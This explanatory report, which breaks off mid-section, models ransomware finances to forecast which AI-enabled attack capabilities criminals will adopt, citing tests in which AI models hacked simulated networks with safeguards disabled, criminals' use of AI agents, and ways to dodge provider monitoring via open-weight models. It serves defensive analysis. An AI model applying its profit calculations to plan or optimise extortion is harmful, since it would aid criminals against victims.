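# Forecasting which AI-enabled attacks will spread using criminal profit models

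## Cybercrime as a business, and what the forecast claims

A criminal profit model is a calculation of what an attack method earns and costs, which analysts use to predict whether criminals will adopt the method. Most cybercriminals work for money, so analysts model them much as economists model small firms, which pay suppliers and staff, compare ways of working, and drop those that stop being profitable. Analysts forecasting AI-enabled attacks want to know which of the many things AI systems can now do in an attack will become ordinary criminal practice. Much of the evidence comes from ransomware, a form of extortion in which criminals lock a victim's data, usually by encryption, and demand payment to unlock it. Leaked chat logs and court cases have made the finances of several ransomware groups public.

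Tests suggest that AI models can already break into some simulated company networks without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, and its hardest, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a post of 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed each time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions were favourable, since AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In May, AISI had estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of hacking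 task a model can finish was doubling every 4.7 months, with the newest models ahead of that trend. It added that such figures do not show how the skill carries over to defended systems in the real world.

Criminals' own use of AI is growing, but it looks more ordinary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in late November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are running AI agents, which are language models that take a series of actions with software tools. The agents are fast, thorough and cheap, but they are also easy to detect, and the NCSC found them exploiting only weaknesses that defenders already knew about. *Beyond the Hype* (Lyne and MacColl, 2026), a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes even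 more modest uses. Members of the BlackBasta ransomware group discussed using ChatGPT for help with phishing emails, faulty code and checking stolen email addresses.

The forecast is about adoption, meaning criminals' regular use of a method in real attacks rather than a demonstration or a single trial. Tests and incident reports are not enough to predict adoption. In a test, the attacker doesn't have to pay for the attempt, negotiate a ransom, or hide the proceeds. Incident reports cover real crime, but they come late, miss attacks nobody noticed, and describe choices criminals made when only weaker models were available. A forecaster also needs some explanation of why a criminal would switch methods.

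Without a model of criminal profits, it is easy to infer harm directly from ability. *Who Pays?* (Surnow, 2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the speed at which AI models now find software flaws, including zero-days (flaws exploited before the software's maker has issued a fix), and concludes that losses from cyberattacks could multiply. It uses attackers' expected payoffs to work out which industries and countries will suffer most, but it assumes that attacks will rise.

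### Who does what in a ransomware attack

In March 2026 a federal court in Indiana sentenced Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St Petersburg, to 81 months in prison. Volkov was an initial access broker, someone who finds ways into victims' systems and sells them to other criminals. According to the US Justice Department's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*, the buyers, among them the Yanluowang ransomware group, encrypted the victims' data and demanded cryptocurrency in return for restoring it and not disclosing what they had stolen. When a victim refused, they posted its files on a public "leak" site. Some victims also got harassing phone calls, according to CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison*.

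ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* reports that Volkov charged up to $1,000 for access to a network and took a percentage of any ransom. Cyber Daily's *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (2025) puts the usual percentage at 15 to 20. Two of the victims paid about $1.5 million between them, and Volkov's cuts were roughly $94,000 and $162,000. His access fee was therefore at most about 1% of even the smaller cut. Access was worth little before monetization, which means turning access to a victim's systems or data into money the criminal can spend.

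Prosecutors called Volkov's buyers co-conspirators, but in the case of another group, ALPHV BlackCat, they distinguished developers from affiliates. Developers wrote and updated the ransomware and ran the websites behind it. Affiliates chose the victims, attacked them, and shared the ransom with the developers. People in the business call this arrangement ransomware-as-a-service. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, from April 2026, concerns three affiliates who all had day jobs in cybersecurity. They agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million in bitcoin in 2023, and the three split the remaining 80% equally, or about $320,000 each.

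Software owners have since begun to attract affiliates by taking a smaller share. The Gentlemen, a group that appeared around mid-2025, offers affiliates 90% and keeps 10%. In May 2026 someone leaked part of its internal chats, and Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) uses them to reconstruct how the group is organised. One administrator builds the software, manages payouts, picks targets and assigns them to teams of two or three, and also seems to carry out some attacks. Other members specialise in particular ways of breaking in, and the group also buys access from outside brokers. Several affiliates often share the 90%. Check Point sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in making criminals look formidable. It also worked from about 44 megabytes of data that the leaker said totalled 16 gigabytes, so its account of the roles may be incomplete.

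Someone then has to negotiate a price with the victim. The Gentlemen opened one negotiation at $250,000 and settled for $190,000. Yanluowang came down much further with a Michigan company, from $15 million to $1 million, if Briefly's *Russian broker pleads guilty to assisting US cyberattacks* is right. The price depends a good deal on what the attackers know about the victim's finances. LockBit, for years one of the largest groups, raised a demand to $4.5 million after learning that the victim had $5 million of insurance, according to Techzine's *Leaked LockBit chats reveal how professional ransomware group operates*.

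Victims hire negotiators too, and one of them, Angelo Martino, was the third man in the BlackCat conspiracy. The Justice Department says that Martino sold BlackCat information about his clients' insurance limits and internal bargaining positions. Police have seized $10 million of his assets.

The last step is laundering. Bitcoin payments stay on a public ledger, which investigators used to trace both of Volkov's cuts. Criminals can hire someone to hide the trail or, like the three BlackCat affiliates, do it themselves.

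If a $1 million ransom were split on the terms in these cases, about $170,000 would go to the access seller and $100,000 to $200,000 to the owner of the software. The people who carried out the attack would keep the remaining $630,000 to $730,000, before paying for laundering. This split is only a rough guide because it combines the terms of different groups.

Some groups have kept most of this work in-house. Conti had departments with their own budgets and a human resources office that constantly interviewed recruits, according to chat logs leaked in 2022 (Krebs on Security, 2022). Others look for partners when they run short of people. In leaked Yanluowang chats examined by The Record, a hacker probably from the HelloKitty gang complained of having dozens of working logins and nobody to use them, and proposed sharing the work.

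In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev give an economic reason for this organisation. Better defences made cybercrime harder and more expensive, and criminals responded as the economist Ronald Coase would have expected, by organising and then specialising. But a chain of separate suppliers is only as reliable as its least reliable member. Garg and Dev expect language models to reduce the expertise each stage needs, so that groups can take some stages, such as customer support for victims, back in-house. Their position paper offers no data to support this prediction and leaves formal models to later work.

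### How extortion came to pay

Early attempts at online extortion made little money. Ransomware became a serious business in the late 2010s. Lyne and MacColl argue that a series of business decisions caused this change and that new technical skill contributed little, since the attacks reused elements that had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade.

The largest change was to extort organisations instead of individuals, because organisations can afford far more. According to Surnow, Colonial Pipeline paid $4.4 million in 2021, the casino operator Caesars $15 million in 2023, and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges $19 million in 2026. Bigger victims justified more labour, so criminals began to run each attack by hand, deciding what data to steal and how much to ask for, instead of releasing software that spread by itself and asked everyone for the same sum. The demands in the Volkov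 case ranged from $300,000 to $15 million. Criminals then specialised, so that a newcomer could buy access and software, and some groups took on the structure of ordinary companies.

Cryptocurrency gave criminals a cheap, dependable way to collect large sums directly from victims anywhere. It was also a new technology that criminals did not invent, which complicates the claim that business models drove everything. Criminals adopted it because difficulty getting paid had been holding them back, and the forecast is that they will adopt AI where it eases a similar constraint.

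Criminal groups developed brands through ransom bargaining. A victim pays before receiving anything and cannot sue if the criminals cheat, so it has to believe that they will keep their word. A group with a known name would lose future ransoms if word got round that paying does not work.

That reasoning is sound for unlocking data, because the victim finds out at once whether the key works, but it is weaker for stolen data. Under double extortion, which *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes as stealing the data before encrypting it, a victim with good backups still faces the threat of publication. Some groups have stopped locking data and demand payment only for not publishing it, which is known as data-only extortion. In both cases the victim is paying for a promise to delete files and can't check whether it is kept. When police from 12 countries took over LockBit's systems in 2024, Britain's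 National Crime Agency found that the group had kept the data even of victims who paid.

Lyne and MacColl conclude from this history that criminals stick with methods that work, and innovate only when doing so raises their profit or restores profit lost to better defences. This is the interpretation of two specialists, and they provide no dataset for checking the timing of each change.

### The forecast as an argument

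Applied to AI, the rule becomes a forecast, which needs four statements:

1. Most attackers want money.
2. They take up a new method only if it pays better than the one they already use.
3. A few steps in an attack limit how much they earn.
4. So the AI capabilities that ease those steps will spread among criminals, and the others will not.

The statement about motive matters because everything after it concerns income. A spy service can afford a method that loses money (see "Attackers who do not work for profit"). NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates AI as unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is right, attackers' motives today are a fair guide to their motives over the next few years.

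An AI method can be profitable and still fail to spread, because a group whose present method works has little reason to spend time and take risks on a new one unless it pays better. "When a new method pays: the attacker's profit equation" sets out this comparison, and "Which victims become worth attacking when costs fall" applies it to organisations that criminals now pass over as too small.

The third statement relies on a bottleneck, the step that limits total income, so that improving other steps adds little. A gang with more stolen logins than people to use them gains almost nothing from cheaper logins. Lyne and MacColl believe that many groups are in that position, and "Which step limits what criminals earn" tests the claim. The answer depends partly on the payment rate, the share of extorted victims who pay, which varies with whose cases the analyst counts. The payment figures are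 under "How many victims pay, and how much".

The conclusion separates uplift from adoption. Uplift is how much AI increases an attacker's success, volume or reach compared with working without it. The forecast is that criminals will mostly not adopt a capability that helps at a step where they have no shortage, even if it gives a great deal of uplift. Adoption should be quicker where criminals are missing out on money. Lyne and MacColl point to stolen data that criminals lack the staff and the English to read, which "Using AI to get more money out of stolen data" covers. "What criminals have adopted so far" compares the forecast with the record up to late 2026, and "From profits to damage" tries to quantify it. Widespread criminal use of an AI capability that eased no limiting step would be evidence against the forecast. "What the profit model can and cannot forecast" discusses how far the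 forecast can be relied on.

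## When a new method pays: the attacker's profit equation

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a one-line model of what an attack is worth to a criminal who wants money:

value = profit per exploit × number of victims affected − development cost

The model assumes the attacker is a capable criminal group, short of money and time, that tries to earn as much as it can over the long run. To earn more, it can get more out of each victim, reach more victims, or spend less on developing the attack. Carlini and colleagues think this explains the popularity of ransomware, which works on any machine that stores data, brings in a lot per victim, and has a ready market of tools for running the extortion. It also explains why criminals neglect software with few users. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, is cheaper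 to build for a program with 10,000 users than for one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper.

The model is too coarse to show which AI tools would help. "Profit per exploit" covers the chance that a victim pays, the size of the payment, the partners' cuts and the hours of work, and AI could change any of these while leaving the rest alone. The model also has no separate price for attempts that fail. Splitting up its terms gives a longer equation:

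profit = N × [s × (r × m × k − h) − c] − F

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of attempts | 1,000 |
| s | chance that an attempt gets in | 0.02 |
| r | payment rate | 0.2 |
| m | payment, when a victim pays | $200,000 |
| k | share the group keeps after splits and laundering | 0.7 |
| h | labour for each victim the group gets into | $10,000 |
| c | cost of each attempt | $5 |
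| F | fixed cost, such as building or buying tools | $50,000 |

The average victim brings in r × m × k, because only some victims pay and the group keeps only part of the money. The group subtracts h for the work each victim takes, whether or not that victim pays. It multiplies the result by s, the fraction of attempts that get in, then subtracts c, which it spends on every attempt. It pays F once, however many victims there are.

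All the values are invented. Measured values for r and m are under "How many victims pay, and how much". The 0.7 for k is close to the share the attackers kept, before laundering, in the Volkov and BlackCat cases. Labour counts as a cost even when nobody draws a salary, because the attacker could spend the hours on something else. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an early cost-benefit analysis of AI-written phishing, priced an attacker's hour at $100. At that rate, $10,000 buys 100 hours of work on each victim.

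### The break-even payment

With these numbers, 1,000 attempts get the group into 20 organisations, and four of them pay a total of $800,000. The group keeps $560,000 of that. Subtracting labour worth $200,000, $5,000 for the attempts and $50,000 in fixed costs leaves a profit of $305,000.

The smallest payment worth pursuing is the one at which a further attempt earns exactly what it costs, so that s × (r × m × k − h) = c. Dividing by s, adding h and dividing by r × k gives the break-even payment:

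m∗ = (c/s + h) / (r × k)

The term c/s is the average cost of one successful entry, which is $250 at $5 an attempt and one success in 50. The break-even payment is then ($250 + $10,000) / 0.14, or about $73,200. Attacking a victim expected to pay less than that would lose money. F doesn't appear because the group pays it whichever victims it picks.

Changing one value at a time gives these results:

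| Change | Break-even payment | Profit on 1,000 attempts, at $200,000 a payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $73,200 | $305,000 |
| Labour per victim (h) falls by 90% | $8,900 | $485,000 |
| Attempts (c) become free | $71,400 | $310,000 |
| Payment rate (r) doubles | $36,600 | $865,000 |
| Chance of getting in (s) doubles | $72,300 | $665,000 |
| Fixed cost (F) halves | $73,200 | $330,000 |

In this example, AI that makes attempts cheaper barely helps the group, because entry accounts for only $250 of the $10,250 it spends on each victim. AI that does the work after entry lowers the break-even payment by almost 90%, which could make it profitable to attack organisations that criminals now ignore (see "Which victims become worth attacking when costs fall"). AI that persuades more victims to pay raises profit most. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that some groups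 are already trying this by using AI to find leverage against victims.

The same change can affect the two columns differently. Doubling the chance of getting in barely changes the break-even payment but more than doubles profit. The higher profit requires another 2,000 hours of labour for the 20 extra victims, which a group already short of people could not supply.

Cheaper attempts would matter more if success were rare. At one success in 10,000, each entry would cost $50,000 and the break-even payment would be about $428,600, so free attempts would cut that payment by more than 80%. Cheaper attempts would also matter for theft that needs no negotiation. If a thief can take the money directly, r is 1 and h is close to zero, so the break-even amount in the example falls to about $357, all of it due to the cost of attempts.

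*CyberChainBench* (2026) tests AI agents on this kind of theft, using flaws in smart contracts, the blockchain programs that hold and move money. On exploiting the flaws, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at a cost of $0.37 a case, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. A thief could therefore get most of the available performance from one of the cheapest models.

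The cost is even lower for phishing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating an email tailored to one person at $0.002 to $0.004. This excludes the cost of sending the email and getting it past filters, but making the writing even cheaper can't change anyone's profit much.

### Blocking attacks and refusing to pay

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar condition from the defender's side. Attacking becomes unprofitable once the chance of blocking an attempt exceeds 1 − cost/benefit, where the benefit is what a successful attack brings in. In the example, a successful entry is worth $18,000 after labour and an attempt costs $5, so defenders would have to block more than 99.97% of attempts. If they made each attempt ten times as expensive, they would still have to block 99.7%.

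If the share of victims who pay falls below h/(m × k), about 7% here, the group loses money on the average victim however easily it gets in. A tool that cut labour by 90% would lower that threshold to about 0.7%, so labour-saving AI could keep extortion profitable even if far fewer victims paid.

### What a lower fixed cost changes

Fixed costs determine how large an operation must be to break even. In the example, each attempt earns $355 on average, so the group needs 141 attempts to recover its $50,000. Halving the fixed cost F would halve the number of attempts needed, but each victim would still have to be worth $73,200.

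*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates how many people a criminal must target before AI phishing pays better than an ordinary job, after the cost of building the tool. The number is 2,859 if a high share of successful lures turn into money, 10,213 at a medium share and 54,123 at a low one. The estimate varies nineteenfold with this share, which the researchers had to assume. A criminal who can now get an AI agent to build the tool would need fewer targets than the paper estimated in 2024.

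Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to software flaws. If finding a flaw and writing the exploit costs even $1,000, they argue, an attacker needs at least several thousand possible victims to expect any profit. AI that finds flaws cheaply would therefore make it profitable to attack software with fewer users. It would help much less for a ransomware crew that already has more ways in than it can use.

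### Two rules for switching

The equation gives the profit from a method, but a forecaster also needs to know how criminals choose between methods. A profit maximiser switches whenever a new method earns more after subtracting the cost of switching. A satisficer looks for a new method only when income falls below an acceptable level.

Suppose the group in the example could buy the tool that cuts labour by 90%. A maximiser would want it at once, since profit would rise from $305,000 to $485,000. A satisficer who regards $250,000 as enough would not buy it. If the payment rate then dropped from 20% to 15%, profit would fall to $165,000 and the satisficer would start looking for a better method. With the tool, the group would make a profit of $345,000 at the lower payment rate.

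Lyne and MacColl argue in their RUSI commentary that criminals stick with what works, partly because poorly defended victims are in almost unlimited supply. This leans towards the satisficer view. They expect criminals to keep experimenting with AI agents but think wide adoption is unlikely unless existing methods become much less profitable. Yet they also allow for innovation that raises profit, which is a maximiser's motive. Both views can be right if the cost of changing methods uses up most of the gain. Much of the disagreement over how fast AI will spread is therefore about the size of that cost.

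The timing of the forecast depends on whether criminals seek the highest profit (maximisers) or settle for an acceptable one (satisficers). Maximisers should adopt new methods when better or cheaper tools are released, while satisficers should do so after bad years, when fewer victims pay or the police break up a group's partnerships. The population is probably mixed, and a group in trouble can test a tool before others adopt it. Lyne and MacColl describe most cybercriminals as followers, who might copy a method once somebody else had shown that it was profitable. Competition for affiliates could also push a contented group to change, because affiliates can leave for a group that earns them more.

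### The work-averse attacker

The best evidence on how slowly attackers change methods concerns software exploits. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) tries to explain why criminals leave most known flaws alone. Earlier studies had found attacks on only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, although security advice commonly assumed that attackers would use any serious flaw they could.

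Their model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of low-value computers. Such an attacker pays a large sum to develop an exploit and very little to keep using it. Income then shrinks as owners install patches. A new exploit restores some of the lost income and reaches machines the old one could not, but the attacker has to pay the development cost again. The best time to introduce it, with some of the letters changed to avoid confusion with the profit equation, is

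T∗ = (1/δ) × ln[C/v − (δ/(λ + δ)) × G]

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, v the income from each machine, G the number of extra machines the new exploit can reach, λ the rate at which owners patch, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future money. C/v is the number of machines the attacker must compromise to recover the cost of the exploit. The attacker waits longer to adopt a new exploit if it costs more, and less time if it reaches more machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no extra machines, so the attacker should rarely adopt one.

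Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. Each of their roughly 2.3 million observations paired an attack with a later attack on a similar machine. As the model implied, attackers mostly relied on one exploit per software version and preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. When a computer was attacked again within about 800 days, the second attack was more likely to use the old exploit than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

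Allodi and colleagues describe attackers who won't build a new tool while the old one gives satisfactory results, which sounds like satisficing. In the mathematics, though, the attacker maximises profit, and waiting is the most profitable choice when a new exploit is expensive. Long delays are consistent with both satisficing and profit maximisation.

One exception might fit either a maximiser or a satisficer. Attackers used two exploits against Internet Explorer 7, and the second cost almost nothing because its code was nearly a copy of the first's. A maximiser would adopt a second exploit that was nearly free. But both exploits were unreliable, so a satisficer unhappy with the first might have done the same.

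The study has other limits. Its simpler statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Symantec's records couldn't show which attacks came from the same criminal, and the results for server software were mixed. Allodi and colleagues also raise other explanations, such as a shortage of people able to write exploits or difficulty finding suppliers. They think a shortage is less likely because many sellers compete in underground markets.

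The data are from 2013 or earlier, when writing an exploit took scarce human skill. As C approaches zero, the attacker no longer has a reason to wait. Allodi and colleagues note that their attacker then becomes the all-powerful attacker of older security models, who can use a new exploit at any time. The slow pace they measured is therefore weak evidence about an attacker whose AI agent can write exploits for a few dollars. It is better evidence about changes that stay expensive, such as finding new partners or learning a different kind of extortion.

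### Switching costs and unreliable tools

Switching pays when the extra profit per year, multiplied by the number of years the new method lasts, exceeds the cost of changing over. If the group in the example spent $100,000 on a developer and lost three months' profit while it reorganised, switching to the labour-saving tool would cost about $176,000. The tool would add $180,000 a year to the group's profit, so the group would recover that cost in just under a year.

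A criminal can't count on a tool lasting that long, because a company that hosts an AI model can watch how customers use it and close accounts. If that happened after six months, the group would have gained $90,000, less than it spent on switching. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, 2026) point out that criminals can avoid this by running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on their own machines. Switching also costs less if a specialist develops the tool and sells it as a service, as specialists did with ransomware. Lyne and MacColl think this could happen with AI that searches stolen data for leverage.

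AI tools also make mistakes, but Carlini and colleagues don't consider this much of an obstacle. If 1% or 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, they argue, the attacker loses only 1% or 10% of the value. Zhuo and colleagues similarly argue that when agents can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, a few successes can pay for all the failures.

That reasoning holds for mistakes made while getting in. In the example, a 10% fall in s would lower profit by about 12%, because fixed costs stay the same. Mistakes made after entry can reduce profit more. Suppose the tool that cuts labour by 90% also negotiates badly, so that half as many victims pay. The break-even payment still falls, to about $17,900, but profit on victims who would pay $200,000 drops from $305,000 to $205,000. A group attacking large companies would therefore do better to keep its human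 negotiators, while a group that attacks small firms and could not afford human negotiators might adopt the tool.

A failed attempt can also cost the attacker more than the computing it uses, because it may alert the victim's security staff or reveal how the group works. Britain's NCSC found the AI agents it saw in late 2026 easy to detect, so a criminal who counts only a few dollars of computing per attempt might be leaving out most of the cost.

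### The risk of arrest

The expected cost of arrest also grows with the number of victims. Suppose each break-in adds a 0.1% chance of arrest, and the group treats arrest as a $5 million loss. That adds $5,000 to the expected cost of each victim and raises the break-even payment from $73,200 to about $108,900. Cutting labour by 90% would now lower the break-even payment to about $44,600 instead of $8,900, because the $5,000 stays the same. Automation would therefore bring a proportionally smaller gain to a group that worries about prison.

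Some evidence suggests that criminals respond to this risk. ITPro's *Ransomware cartels are fragmenting into volatile splinter groups* reports a talk by Will Lyne, the cyber crime chief of London's Metropolitan Police and a co-author of the RUSI commentary. Lyne said that, after police operations against groups such as LockBit, criminals had learned that running one large brand was "actually quite bad for business". Large operators were splitting into smaller groups. As a police officer, Lyne may be biased about the effect of police work, but he is also well placed to see it.

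AI could raise or lower the risk. Using a hosted model leaves records with the company that runs it, which investigators could request. But a group that replaced some of its members with software would have fewer people who could leak its chats, as happened to The Gentlemen, or testify against it. The net effect probably differs from tool to tool.

### The Adversarial Discount

So far the defender's behaviour has been fixed. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI and respond to each other. In simplified form, the chance of a breach is

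breach chance = p × A / [p × A + (1 − p) × (1 + E × D)]

where p is the chance when neither side uses AI, A is the factor by which the attacker's AI strengthens the attack, and D is the amount the defender has invested in AI. E is how much each unit of that investment achieves. The attacker's AI raises A and lowers E, for example by learning to evade a detection system. Bono calls the loss in E the adversarial discount. It matters only if the defender has invested something, because otherwise there is no defence to wear down. More defensive AI can therefore make AI more valuable to the attacker.

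In an invented example, p is 2%, and the attacker's AI strengthens attacks by only 10% but halves the effectiveness of the defence. As before, each successful entry is worth $18,000 after labour.

| Defender's investment (D) | Breach chance, attacker without AI | Breach chance, attacker with AI | Extra profit from AI on 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.20% | $35,000 |
| 1 | 1.01% | 1.47% | $84,000 |
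| 4 | 0.41% | 0.74% | $61,000 |
| 20 | 0.10% | 0.20% | $19,000 |

If adopting AI cost $50,000, it would be worth the money for this attacker against a moderately defended victim, but not against an undefended or very well defended one. Bono likewise finds that the attacker's best level of AI investment can rise at first as defence improves and later fall. The defender is still better off investing, since the breach chance goes down in every row, even where the attacker has more reason to adopt AI.

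The result depends on what the attacker's AI is good at. If it doubled the strength of attacks without weakening the defence, it would be worth most against an undefended victim and less as D increased. Bono's paper is theoretical and does not measure which effect is larger.

Bono suggests that the AI arms race began once defenders had deployed enough AI to justify attackers' fixed cost of adopting it. Until then, attackers preferred conventional methods. Bono puts that fixed cost at about zero today and concludes that attackers will use AI whatever defenders do. That is hard to reconcile with Lyne and MacColl's observation that ransomware groups mostly use AI for small tasks. The most likely explanation is that a model can be nearly free, but using it still takes time, requires reorganisation and carries risk. If so, Bono's account of a threshold may still apply to more ambitious uses.

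Under either adoption rule, a forecaster should expect more criminal use of AI against industries that have recently improved their defences. Better defence reduces a satisficer's income, which pushes them to look for new methods, and it can push a maximiser towards AI by raising the return on it. The rules lead to different forecasts when defence becomes very strong. Bono's attacker then invests less in AI, whereas a satisficer whose income has collapsed keeps looking for new methods or finds other work.

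Defenders can weaken the effect by sharing information between their warning systems. A company has to protect many entry points, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, with a limited number of people to examine the alerts. In Bono's model, if the company divides a fixed capacity among ten entry points and shares no information between them, the attacker's initial advantage is ten times what it would be with one. If half the information is shared, the advantage is about 1.8 times as large, and with full sharing the number of entry points makes no difference.

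Sharing information between companies could do more, because a criminal campaign may be visible only across many victims. But each company that contributes gets only a small part of the benefit, so Bono argues, without a formal proof, that companies will share too little and spend too much on private defences that mainly send attackers elsewhere. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, but they also think that coordination among defenders could eventually reverse this.

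## How many victims pay, and how much

Most extorted organisations now refuse to pay. Recent estimates of the payment rate are mostly between 15% and 31%, although two surveys put it at about half. Estimates of the typical payment range from about $60,000 to $769,000. The payment rate and the typical payment are r and m in the profit equation, so a forecaster needs to know whose cases each estimate covers.

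### Negotiators' own cases

Coveware handles extortion cases for victims, including negotiations, and publishes figures from those cases every quarter. Its owner, Veeam, sells backup software and gains when companies believe they can recover without paying. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). That figure comes from a passage about data-only extortion, so it may leave out cases in which criminals locked data. Among victims who paid, the median payment was $400,000 and the average was $1,025,278. The security company GuidePoint, which also negotiates for victims, had a payment rate below 21% in the same quarter, according to Trent (2026) in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*.

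A quarter earlier, only 15% of Coveware's data-only victims paid, a record low (Coveware, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*). The median payment that quarter was $150,000 and the average was about $1.88 million. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* and Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) extend the series back through 2025. Values marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes Coveware reported a quarter later.

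| Quarter | Median payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | about $400,000 | about $1.1 million |
| July–September 2025 | $140,000 | $376,941 |
| October–December 2025 | $325,000 | $591,988 |
| January–March 2026 | about $300,000 | about $681,000 |
| April–June 2026 | $150,000 | $1,880,612 |
| July–September 2026 | $400,000 | $1,025,278 |

In the spring of 2026 the median payment halved while the average nearly tripled. Coveware attributes this to a handful of "lumpy" payments, many from law firms whose client records the Silent Ransom Group had threatened to publish. In the summer the median rose and the average fell.

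The sample is probably small. Coveware doesn't publish its number of cases, but the percentages it gives for industry and company size in the second quarter all match whole numbers out of 99. If it had 99 cases and about a fifth of the victims paid, the average is based on about 20 payments. A single payment of $19 million, which Surnow reports for the law firm Weil, would raise an average based on 20 payments by nearly $1 million. The median is steadier but also jumps. Its 167% rise in the third quarter only returned it to its level 15 months earlier.

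In principle, the profit equation needs the average payment, because a group's total income is the number of payments times the average payment. But the average across Coveware's cases may not match what any actual group collects. With the invented costs from the previous section and a 15% payment rate, a group that collects the second-quarter median of $150,000 from each payer makes about $5,500 per victim after labour and entry costs. A group that collects the second-quarter average makes about $187,000. The average was that high because one group had found a few very rich victims with unusually sensitive files, so a forecaster who used it would wrongly conclude that extortion was very profitable for every group. The group with the rich victims also does a lot of human work on each firm, so its labour costs are probably well above the $10,000 in the example.

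### Payments traced on the blockchain

Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain-tracing services, counts payments to digital wallets that it has linked to ransomware. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, it collects wallet addresses from ransom notes and dark-web posts. This captures payments that victims never disclosed, but misses payments to wallets that nobody has yet identified.

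Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts payments in 2025, the latest full year, at about $820 million, 8% below the $892 million of 2024. The 2024 figure is more complete, because investigators link many payments to criminals months after the event. Chainalysis first estimated 2024 at $813 million, and ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* mentions a larger revision, of 24%, to the 2022 figure. First estimates rose by about 1% from 2024 to 2025, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million.

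Criminals' income stayed flat even though the tracking site eCrime.ch counted 50% more victims claimed by them. Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the earlier payment rates as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

Victims' behaviour is unlikely to have changed enough in one year to cut the share who paid from 64% to 28%, and other data do not show such a fall. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including response firms, police forces and insurance brokers. In its latest data, from October 2024 to November 2025, 31% of ransomware victims paid. The year before, 35% paid, according to Paubox's *Why 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay last year*. Verizon and Chainalysis therefore agree that around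 30% paid in 2025 but disagree sharply about 2024.

One possible explanation is that Chainalysis's rate depends on the number of victims that criminals claim, which jumped. If the rate is payments divided by claims, the number of payments fell by about a third. Since total revenue barely moved, most of the lost payments must have been small. That would help explain why the median payment more than quadrupled, even if no victim paid more than a similar victim would have a year earlier.

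US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) counts the reports that concern ransomware. Reported payments fell from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, while the number of incidents barely changed (1,512 and 1,476). Chainalysis also found $1.1 billion in 2023 and a lower total in 2024. FinCEN warns that its data include attempted payments as well as completed ones and cover only what financial institutions noticed.

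FinCEN's median for 2024 was $155,257, which is 12 times Chainalysis's. Banks and insurers are probably more likely to notice large payments than small ones. In FinCEN's data, the median was also much lower for victims of Phobos ransomware ($32,500) than for victims of Hive ($411,283), so an overall median can change a great deal when one group replaces another.

### Why surveys find that half of victims pay

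Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of organisations whose data was encrypted paid the ransom. Sophos, which sells security products, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had faced a ransomware attack in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data at 1,214 of these organisations, and most of the others stopped the attack before encryption. The payers make up about 27% of all 2,158, close to the figures from Verizon and Chainalysis.

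The same calculation for earlier editions shows where the decline came from:

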